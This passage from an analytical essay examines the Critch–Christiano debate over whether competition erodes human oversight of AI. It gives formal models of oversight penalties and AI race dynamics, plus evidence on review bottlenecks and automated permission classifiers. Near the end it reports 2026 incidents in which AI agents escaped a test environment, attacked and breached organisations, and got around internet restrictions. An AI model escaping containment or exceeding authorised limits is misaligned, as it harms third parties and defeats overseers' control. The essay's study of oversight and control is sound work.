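If every board would prefer a world with check-ins, their AIs could try to negotiate one. Critch acknowledged that his stories would have been clearer if he had written "bargaining failure" in more places, and Christiano agreed that an aligned system doesn't automatically succeed at bargaining. They disagreed about how much of the problem would remain once people had AI systems that served them faithfully.

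Kosoy found it plausible that solving single-user alignment would also solve cooperation between AI systems. People could ask their first AI systems, even uncooperative ones, to design cooperative successors. An uncooperative AI would also have a reason to make itself cooperative if it saw even a small chance that others were doing the same. She wanted more research on both points.

Her second point requires AIs to recognise each other's intentions. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two firms get 3 each if both keep oversight and 1 each if both drop it. A firm could instead keep oversight only when it can verify that its rival follows the same policy. It would then get 3 against such a rival and 1 against one that always drops oversight. If it always dropped oversight itself, it would get 1 against either. So, as Kosoy says, even a small chance of meeting a like-minded rival is enough to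 make the conditional policy better, provided that verification is reliable and takes few resources.

Another commenter asked why the automated chief executives wouldn't do this unprompted. Each could work out where the acceleration was leading, propose a joint scheme to its board, and then approach the other companies. One obstacle might be antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may agree among themselves. Critch mentioned it as a reason boards might fail to reach an agreement. tkgilbert, however, expects that preventing these failures might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. Both could be right, but a regulator would need to distinguish agreements to keep human oversight from agreements to keep prices high, and companies could make both at the same meeting.

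One commenter described a case where bargaining fails between two mostly aligned AIs. Each gives a weight of 0.9 to human values and 0.1 to controlling resources, and both have learned to play a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. If the only equilibrium is ruthless competition for resources, their competition makes the Earth uninhabitable. The commenter also gave two reasons to doubt the example. An AI that chose actions based on what its users would approve of would not play that equilibrium, and systems that bargained so badly would probably be bad at acquiring resources too.

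Critch replied to this sort of doubt that bargaining might work for simple objectives and fail for complicated ones. Companies can easily agree to increase production, whereas "safeguarding human values" is hard to write into a contract. He drew on the computer engineer Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with shared values coordinate better than mixed groups. In Critch's example, two cultures both want to preserve human values, but one of them develops a subculture that cares mainly about efficient business. Its success threatens the other culture, which responds by allowing a similar subculture of its own. The two subcultures then cooperate with each other better than their parent cultures do, and eventually displace the parent cultures.

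Christiano couldn't see why the subcultures would cooperate. Suppose the United States and China both make widgets. An American firm that freely shared its methods with Chinese firms would lose money, so competition would eliminate it. The surviving firms would sell their knowledge for as much as they could, which would also benefit the United States. Critch answered that two monopolies could still agree to charge each other less if both gained from it.

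Such deals exist. Suppose a monopoly sells a part to another monopoly, which sells the finished product, and customers buy $12 - p$ units at price $p$. If production costs nothing and each firm sets its own best price, the supplier charges 6, the seller charges 9, and they sell 3 units for a combined profit of 27. If they agree on a final price of 6, they sell 6 units and share 36. But customers also gain from this deal, and two firms devoted to human welfare could make it just as easily. The example therefore doesn't explain why companies that care only about production should be better at making deals than companies that care about people, and on this point Christiano's argument is stronger.

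Critch has more support on the general question. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that aligning several powerful AI systems is not enough to address the risk of catastrophic bargaining failure between them, and that developers cannot safely leave the problem to the systems. One difficulty is that the AIs would first have to agree on how to bargain, and a procedure that is good for one user may be bad for another. In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, some commercial models cooperated much better than others, which adds a little evidence, although nobody had asked the models to negotiate for a user.

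The main question is whether aligning each AI with its own user also leads to good bargaining between users. An aligned AI has a motive to find any deal that would leave its user better off, and a capable one should be good at finding it. This helps a lot for the boards in Critch's story, which all want the same agreement. It helps much less when one user expects to win the race, or when the harm falls on people who have no AI bargaining for them. In those cases, faithful AI advisers might only make each side better at pursuing a conflict that its user has chosen.

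### What the two sides conceded

By the end of the discussion, the positions were closer than the post suggests. Critch denied believing that cooperation itself is the problem. The closest view he held was that people are failing to cooperate on alignment, and that solving this takes skill at both cooperation and alignment. Shah wrote that the story would no longer seem very plausible if people removed or greatly reduced either the misalignment or the failure to coordinate, and Critch agreed. By Critch's account, then, the Production Web mixes the agentic and structural chains, and much better alignment could prevent it.

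In the story, boards accept less aligned AI because it is more capable. Christiano argued that better alignment methods would reduce what they have to give up, so even someone who blames competition should want them. Critch accepted that such methods would make the trade-off less tempting, but he expected technology companies to fund them anyway and thought an additional researcher would do more good by working on bargaining. Christiano doubted that commercial incentives would be enough, because many customers would be reasonably happy with an AI that merely appeared to do a good job.

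Critch's own account of deployment somewhat supports that doubt. He expects companies to release an AI once it is reliable enough to protect or increase their competitive advantage. That is a much lower standard than being safe for everyone if all companies do the same.

Critch had also become less pessimistic. He put the chance of extinction through a race of this kind at 10 per cent or more this century, and said the figure had fallen significantly over about three years as computer scientists discussed the risks more openly and governments pressed for regulation. One reader who replied to the later review granted that Critch had shown that important problems can arise without agency, but thought that the biggest ones do involve agency and that the post distracted from them.

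## How costly human oversight must be for competition to remove it

Critch and Christiano both accepted that a company might grow more slowly if it kept people in charge or spent money on them. They disagreed in part over the size of this slowdown, which Christiano expected to be tiny and Critch thought could be large enough in the early years to decide the outcome. The fourth link of the structural chain depends on how large the slowdown is and whether keeping people involved has benefits that outweigh it.

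### How long a small penalty takes

Imagine an economy with two kinds of firm, identical except that people oversee the AI systems in one kind. In each cycle of growth, the firms with oversight multiply by a fraction $s$ less than the rest. If the rest double and $s$ is 5 per cent, for example, the firms with oversight grow to 1.9 times their previous size. Let $p$ be their share of all business. Their odds against the rest, $p/(1-p)$, then shrink by the same factor every cycle:

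$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = (1-s)^t\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

This is selection alone, the first term of the Price equation. For firms with oversight to fall from 90 to 10 per cent of the economy, the ratio of their share to that of other firms has to fall from 9 to 1/9, a factor of 81. That takes $\ln 81 / (-\ln(1-s))$ cycles.

| Penalty per cycle | Cycles to fall from 90% to 10% | If a cycle lasts a month | If a cycle lasts a week |
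|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,392 | 366 years | 84 years |
| 1% | 437 | 36 years | 8 years |
| 5% | 86 | 7 years | 20 months |
| 20% | 20 | 20 months | 20 weeks |

In this model, any penalty above zero eventually removes nearly all oversight. The size of the penalty affects only how long this takes, and the length of a cycle matters just as much. An industry in which firms grow and fail over many years could keep oversight for centuries despite a 1 per cent penalty. If managers copied the most successful AI set-up every week, the same penalty would remove most oversight in about eight years.

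A larger head start delays the decline less than one might expect. With a 5 per cent penalty, firms that begin with 90 per cent of the economy fall to 10 per cent in 86 cycles, while firms that begin with 99 per cent take 132.

The penalty $s$ is a loss of growth, which can be very different from the wages of the human reviewers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), human code review has become the constraint on Anthropic's work. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, which says that when one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts increasingly limit the overall speed.

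Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project takes 80 days to write and 20 to review, and that a firm's growth depends only on how fast it finishes projects. A firm that reviews its work takes 100 days per project and a rival that skips review takes 80, so the careful firm finishes 20 per cent fewer projects in the same time. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the careful firm takes 28 days and its rival takes 8, so the careful firm finishes 71 per cent fewer, although its reviewers work as fast as before. It could hire more reviewers, which costs money, or let the AI start the next project while people review the last one, which means building on unreviewed work.

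By the same arithmetic, the penalty can be small. If every project needs a factory that takes 300 days to build, the careful firm finishes in 328 days and its rival in 308, a penalty of 6 per cent. Competition should therefore remove oversight sooner in software or finance than in mining or construction, at least until AI speeds up the building too.

### What could make oversight pay

Firms that drop oversight may also lose something by it. Let $c$ be the cost of oversight as a fraction of growth, and let $h$ be the fraction of growth that firms without oversight lose to the errors, fines and departing customers that oversight would have prevented. The odds then change by a factor of

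$$\frac{1-c}{1-h}$$

in each cycle. Now there is a threshold. If $c$ is 5 per cent and $h$ is 3 per cent, oversight still declines, though more slowly. If $h$ is 8 per cent, the firms with oversight gain ground, and would rise from 10 to 90 per cent of the economy in about 137 cycles. This is the difference between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt from the opening section, except that here nobody needs to trust a rival, because oversight pays whatever the rival does.

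Courts can raise $h$ by making firms pay for the harm they cause, but a firm can't lose more than everything it has. If firms without oversight have a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident in each cycle, then even bankrupting every firm that has one raises $h$ to only 2 per cent, which is less than an oversight cost of 5 per cent. Compulsory insurance could raise $h$ further. If an accident does harm worth three times the firm's value, a fair premium for a firm without oversight would be 6 per cent of its value per cycle, so oversight would be cheaper.

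Accidents that strike many firms at once complicate this. Suppose all the firms without oversight use the same AI model, and a flaw in it destroys 95 per cent of their business once every 50 cycles. If oversight costs 5 per cent, the firms that keep it start at 90 per cent of the economy, fall to about 41 per cent just before the first accident, and recover to 93 per cent after it. Firms with oversight win in the long run, but most of the economy is operating without it by the time of the accident. This result also requires that the firms with oversight, and everyone else, can survive the accident.

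Some customers will pay extra for a human doctor or a human-edited newspaper, and this demand could stop the decline of human oversight partway. If the premium is worth 10 per cent of growth when oversight is very rare, and falls steadily to nothing when every firm has it, then at a cost of 5 per cent, half of all business will end up with human oversight. This is because the premium exceeds the cost only when less than half of business has oversight.

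Regulators can go further and close a market to firms without oversight. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the law already requires qualified people to answer for nuclear reactors, drug manufacture and company accounts. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' abilities and limits, although it doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. But the 2026 revision of American guidance on managing the risks of banks' models leaves out generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are new and changing fast. Protected markets also help only while they grow as fast as the rest of the economy. If hospitals and courts keep their human staff but other sectors grow faster, human oversight declines as a share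 of the economy, following the same equation as before.

A more basic problem with most of these counter-pressures is that customers and insurers want fewer errors and have little reason to care whether a person or another AI system prevents them. A firm that replaces its human reviewers with automated ones that catch as many errors gets the same benefit without the delay. Human oversight therefore has to be better than automated oversight, not just better than none. The exceptions are rules that specifically require a person and customers who specifically want one.

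### The cost of spending on people

Keeping people in control of decisions and spending resources on what people want are separate costs to a firm. The battery company bears the first when its board takes a week to approve a deal, and the second when its shareholders take a dividend that the company could have spent on a new factory. A firm could bear either cost without the other. Some of the confusion in the debate comes from people taking arguments that the second cost is tiny and applying them to the first.

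Shulman made the argument about spending with an extreme case, two civilisations that compete to colonise space. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill the stars with people leading rich and happy lives, and the "Locusts" only want to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians can spread almost as fast as the Locusts, who spend nothing on happiness, if they wait until afterwards to create happy lives. Each civilisation sends out probes that build copies of themselves, and a probe needs a vast store of data for navigation and engineering anyway. An instruction to create good lives later might add a billionth to that store. Since the data is only a small part of the probe's mass, the instruction might slow the probe by a trillionth. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind after the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years.

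In an infinite universe, even a penalty of a trillionth would eventually be decisive, as in the bare model. But the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race ends before such a small penalty can decide it. Shulman added that computers can compare copies and correct errors, so the instruction would not mutate away as a gene might. The economist Robin Hanson, who had earlier described how colonists might burn up most resources in a race for the frontier, agreed that patient colonists could keep a large share, but pointed out that they would need to start with a large part of the frontier and have a lot of foresight and self-control.

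Christiano cited this argument against Critch and added an example about saving rates. If the average saving rate is 99 per cent and one person saves only 95 per cent, he estimated that her share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The exact figure depends on how saving affects growth. If growth is proportional to saving, she gives up about 4 per cent of the growth rate, and her share falls to $10{,}000^{-0.04}$, or about 0.69, of its original size. She keeps about half her share or more in either case, and Christiano noted that taxes typically move much more than this from high savers to low savers. An investor who gave up half the growth rate over the same period would keep only about a hundredth of her original share.

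Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives a more general version of this reasoning. The name comes from games like noughts and crosses, where the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it instead. The assumption is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources could use a comparable one to gain about as much, and decide later what to use that influence for. If this holds, people who start with 99 per cent of the world's resources should end up with roughly 99 per cent of the influence, and $s$ is close to zero.

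The people would need AI systems that worked for them and were as capable as the unaligned ones, so the assumption presupposes much of what alignment research is trying to achieve. Even with such help, people can't copy some strategies. For example, an AI that doesn't breathe can threaten to poison the air, but people can't safely make the same threat. A commenter also saw a tension between respecting users' short-term preferences and competing in the long term, because people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to adopt it. An AI that waits for its user to understand and approve each step can use only the strategies that the user understands in time.

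The Eudaimonians' probes keep their purpose for billions of years without anyone reviewing what they do, and the strategy-stealing assumption also works best if people let their AI systems act freely. These arguments therefore support the claim that an economy could serve human ends and still grow almost as fast as it otherwise would. They don't show that it could grow that fast while people kept checking and controlling it, which matters to anyone who values human control in itself or doubts that the AI systems are reliable enough to leave alone.

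Critch agreed that supporting people costs very little in the long run. He was worried about the early period, when several powers are developing transformative AI at once and short-sighted organisations that care only about power could quickly outgrow the rest. He thought each of their advantages might be too small to trigger regulation, but that together they could be large enough to matter. In the model, a 20 per cent penalty that lasts for 20 cycles and then vanishes cuts the share of the economy held by firms with oversight from 90 per cent to about 9 per cent. Unless something later reverses that loss, it is permanent, even though the average penalty over cosmic time is practically zero. Critch and Shulman could therefore both be right about the period each was discussing.

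Critch's example of the two cultures and their business-minded subcultures explains more about how an early advantage would spread than about where it would come from. Avoiding the delays of human checking would be a simpler source. Those delays should also be longest early on, before anyone knows which AI systems can safely run without checks.

### What checking costs

To estimate the penalty directly, researchers would need to compare the growth of similar firms with and without human oversight. The available studies measure narrower things, mostly in software development, where AI agents already do a lot of the work and leave detailed records.

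A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that compared people and AI on single tasks. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Compared with the better of the two, the combination tended to do better when people were stronger at the task and worse when the AI was. The systems tested are all now obsolete, but the pattern suggests that a human check could reduce accuracy as well as take time once the AI is better at the task.

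*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review before adding them to the main code. By April 2026 output per engineer had nearly doubled. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

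AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer than other pull requests to go from first human review to merging, even when He and colleagues compared work by the same author in the same month and adjusted for its size. They attracted about 9 per cent more human comments but no more rounds of revision, which suggests that reviewers spent longer on them without finding more to fix. This extra review time belongs in $c$, but it isn't the whole penalty, because the study compared two kinds of reviewed code rather than reviewed with unreviewed code. A 20 per cent delay also needn't reduce a firm's output by 20 per cent if people do other work in the meantime.

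The company mostly solved its problem by checking less. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Even so, developers did not undo merged changes more often, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If less human review had let many more serious errors through, one would expect some sign of it in these measures, so the study gives a little evidence that $h$ was small for this company. But the number of undone changes is a crude measure that can miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain, and He and colleagues say they can't rule out such problems.

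Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test of what human checks prevent. Claude Code is a coding agent that used to ask its user for permission before running many commands. In auto mode, a separate automated classifier checks the commands instead. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent, while auto mode stopped 937, or 89 per cent. The testers' success rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

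Whether competition removes human oversight depends largely on how much a person adds to the automated check. The testers stopped only 6 commands that auto mode would have allowed. Using both would therefore have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, but would have interrupted people dozens of times. On these figures, even a very small burden would be enough for competition to remove the human check.

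This result should be treated with caution. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had less reason to read carefully because they were not protecting their own code. The sampled commands were also obviously dangerous. The classifier missed 12 per cent of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed to get past it, and 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it. A person might catch an error that both the agent and the classifier miss, and Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

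Anthropic also gives what looks like the closest figure to a direct estimate of $s$. Among its business customers that have adopted auto mode, users of the mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests. If the mode caused the whole difference, and output translated directly into growth, approving each action by hand would carry a penalty of 20 per cent, enough for the share using hand approval to fall from 90 to 10 per cent in 20 cycles. Neither assumption is safe. Anthropic doesn't say that it assigned users to the mode at random, and busy developers may be more likely to choose it. The figure also covers only the approval of individual actions. At Adobe and the robotics company Nuro, agents in auto mode work unattended, but engineers still review the finished pull requests and decide what to accept.

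### What delegation shows

Many of the most widely quoted figures show how much people hand over to AI, not what they would lose by not doing so. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined reviews in open-source projects. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) describes how people use Claude Code. Bodkin and colleagues report Anthropic's figures on its own research, in which Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result.

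| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *On Autopilot?* | Merged pull requests by people working with AI that got no review or comment from anyone else | 79% |
| *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* | Sessions in which Claude Code may act without asking | About 20% for new users, over 40% for experienced ones |
| Anthropic | Permission requests that users approve | 97% |
| Anthropic | Interactive sessions that start with permission requests switched off | 25% |
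| Bodkin and colleagues | Anthropic's research and development work that Claude leads | 26% in August 2026 |

None of these figures measures the penalty. People may stop checking because a rival is gaining on them, but also because they trust the system, are bored, or see that nearly all the requests are harmless. Even a hobbyist with no competitors can click "approve" without reading. The figures support the first and third links of the chain, that AI can replace people in some decisions and that people are relying on it more, but they provide almost no evidence about the fourth.

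Some of the delegation might not reduce control. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without asking more often, but they also interrupt it more often, so some of them seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for problems. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to run a single command. One decision about a plan probably takes less time than a hundred decisions about commands, and people seem to take it more seriously. If firms can reserve human judgement for a few important decisions like this, they might keep much of the benefit of oversight in much less time.

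Human attention is still limited. Bodkin and colleagues studied pull requests in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183 per cent, while human comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of their original level for AI-written work and 46 per cent for work with no detected use of AI. If reviewers had made as many comments as before on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 35 per cent. This is only a rough comparison, but it fits what He and colleagues found at their company, where the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving twice as many as before without comment.

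Competition can also make oversight less burdensome by making it less thorough. The bare model misses this because it treats oversight as something a firm either has or doesn't have. A silent approval takes a few seconds, so it carries almost no competitive penalty and could survive indefinitely, but it prevents almost nothing. A survey might find that people still approve 90 per cent of an industry's AI decisions long after they have stopped understanding them. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Anthropic's definition of work that Claude leads requires a person to approve the output but not to understand it. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

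Real oversight may become more expensive as people get out of practice. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding errors, and on average they did not save much time. If this also happens over years in a job, a firm that wanted to restore proper checks would first have to retrain its staff, making oversight more expensive than if it had never stopped.

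Bodkin and colleagues propose to measure understanding directly with "comprehension audits". An independent auditor would choose a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. Each important part of the design, code and process would need at least one person who understood it, though nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they could explain it. Bodkin and colleagues expect the overhead to be modest because auditors would examine only a sample. But a pause could cost a company far more than the audit, and they acknowledge that developers in a race may be tempted to weaken the audits over time.

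## Whether competitors can agree to hold back

Comprehension audits, like most safeguards, would work better if every developer had to accept them, because then none would fall behind by pausing. The fifth link of the structural chain is the claim that competitors won't agree to such a requirement, even if they would all prefer it. Researchers have examined this claim mainly using models of a race to build powerful AI. In 2026, AI developers also began to pause training and make public pledges, which provides some real-world evidence.

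### A race that one team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random from 0 to $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival's AI works. The enmity $e$ ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

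Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning in place of a rival is worth $se$ to it, because the AI works with probability $s$ and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by $e$. But it also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway. The team stops cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

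$$\frac{\varepsilon s e}{\mu} = \frac{\varepsilon}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this comes to more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where each team knows its own capability and where everyone knows everyone's. With $\mu = 2$, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
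|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, $e = 1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, $e = 0.5$ | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, $e = 1$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and, more surprisingly, more knowledge of the teams' capabilities generally make the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by cutting corners on safety. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity $e$, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a rival close behind takes large risks.

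However, if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the danger, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win. With $\mu = 4$ and $e = 0.5$, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five. When both skill and enmity matter little, public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent if every team knows all capabilities and 78 per cent if each knows only its own.

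These results depend on each team choosing its safety level once, so a team can't slow down, see whether its rival does the same, and speed up again if the rival doesn't. The model also has only one prize, and each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit, so precautions never make a product easier to sell. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster harms all the firms equally. A firm that expected to escape most of the harm would take more risks than the model predicts.

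Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by merging teams, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. A windfall clause, in which a developer promises to share any extraordinary profits, should have a similar effect because the losers would get some of those profits.

### Copying the most successful developer

The teams in that model calculate their best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models a population of developers who tend to copy whoever does best. Safe developers work at speed 1, while unsafe developers work at a higher speed $v$ but have a probability $p$ of a setback that loses them everything. A conditional developer starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move.

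When the prize is close and much larger than any income along the way, the arithmetic is simple. Give each of two safe developers a payoff of 1 for sharing the prize. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize sooner and expects $2v(1-p)$, while the safe one gets almost nothing. Two unsafe developers expect $v(1-p)$ each. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, the payoffs are:

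| Chance of a setback | Safe against safe | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe | Which behaviour spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 2.4 | 1.2 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Unsafe |
| 70% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | Safe |

Han and colleagues call the range from 33 to 78 per cent the "dilemma zone", because developers would do better if they all worked safely but copying still favours unsafe work. Both games from the opening section fall in this range, the prisoner's dilemma at 60 per cent and the stag hunt at 70 per cent. Even in the stag hunt, unsafe behaviour is more likely to take over, because a safe developer loses so badly to an unsafe one.

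With more than two teams, the dilemma zone grows, because a single reckless team can win the race. Conditional developers don't change the result when the prize is close. When the prize is far away, steady income matters more than arriving first, and safe and conditional behaviour mostly prevail. The model then has the opposite dilemma, in which developers would earn more on average if they took more risks.

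That last result reflects Han and colleagues' choice to measure welfare as the developers' average payoff. In the basic model, "unsafe" work can therefore be good for all the developers, even at a 20 per cent chance of a setback. Counting the public too, who might be harmed without sharing the profits, would move the boundary of the dilemma zone to a lower chance of a setback.

People in laboratory races do seem to act conditionally. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices on their opponent's previous behaviour and their own position, and chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. Boeing may be a real example of a company acting unsafely because it was behind. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide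 the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result.

### When safer technology brings more risk

Safety research may give developers less reason to cut corners by making it easier to build safe AI. But they might use the improvement to take bigger risks elsewhere, as a driver with better brakes might drive faster, an effect economists call risk compensation.

Suppose a developer can release a cautious system with a 2 per cent chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 20 per cent chance. The powerful system would raise the developer's chance of beating its rival by 15 percentage points, and the developer considers a disaster as bad as winning is good. It releases the cautious system, because the powerful one would add 18 points of risk for a 15-point gain. Then researchers reduce the powerful system's risk to 12 per cent. That system now adds only 10 points of risk, so the developer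 switches to it, and the chance of disaster rises from 2 to 12 per cent. If researchers later reduce the risk to 1 per cent, disaster becomes less likely than it was at the start.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds this effect in a race between two states. The result depends on competitors initially avoiding the riskiest version of a technology, since those already using it can't respond to an improvement by switching to a riskier one. The invented example exaggerates the effect because a developer with only two options can't move partway between them.

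Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model in which small safety improvements help reckless companies more than careful ones. Reckless companies already build the most powerful systems they can, so they have little room to take more risk. Competition can cancel the benefit of an improvement entirely, but Modeling Cooperation considers a net increase in risk highly unlikely in practice. Such an increase requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins. The model therefore offers some support for the claim that alignment research does harm, but more for the claim that it can do less good than expected.

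### Racing when rivals can respond

AI companies make many decisions over several years and watch each other closely. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face some risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

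Suppose, for illustration, that profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms race and by 5 per cent if both keep pace with safety research. If the risk from racing is constant, both firms do better by pacing once that risk exceeds about 5 per cent a year, but they may still race. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low risk, firms that begin level with safety research can't sustain a permanent joint slowdown. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. At high risk, mutual racing is no longer stable, because a firm would do better to hold back. Faster safety research and more patient firms also favour pacing.

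In this model, the firms restrain themselves without government enforcement because a disaster would ruin them too and because each knows that the other can start racing again. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Transparency therefore helps here, because a firm can respond to what it learns about its rival's behaviour. It mostly does harm in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams learn about their rivals' strength and must choose only once.

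*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models firms that can stop but can't restart. If each learns of the other's stop only after a long delay, both may race until disaster is certain. They may also race because each suspects the other will never stop. Faster detection can both help and hurt when trust is moderate, because each firm may wait to see the other stop first.

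*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result. Its players race however large the shared catastrophe is, because the winner gains so much that no player will accept coming second. One explanation is that a player who expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system next month can't avoid the danger by waiting, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its choice. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can avoid the danger because each can expect the other to respond to restraint, and because the firm that falls behind can catch up.

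### What the developers did in 2026

The heads of two leading companies have described their position as a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

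In February, Anthropic weakened the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is roughly what we would expect from the fifth link, since a company that had promised to stop alone decided that competition made this impractical. The title of Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* was premature, however, because voluntary pauses followed within months.

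In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hundreds of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it then paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anadolu Agency had reported in July that Anthropic's models breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

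OpenAI paused again in September. Press Trust of India reported that the company had stopped training and tool use for its most capable models, with some exceptions, after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

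More than 1,200 employees of rival companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for a slowdown. They disagreed about what to do with such tools. One signatory from Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but still preferred planning for it to improvising in a crisis.

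On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to pace itself in three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, common standards among democratic countries, and then a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord committing them to internal controls, an internal team to oversee those controls, outside assessment and a board committee. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, these commitments go little further than the companies' earlier promises.

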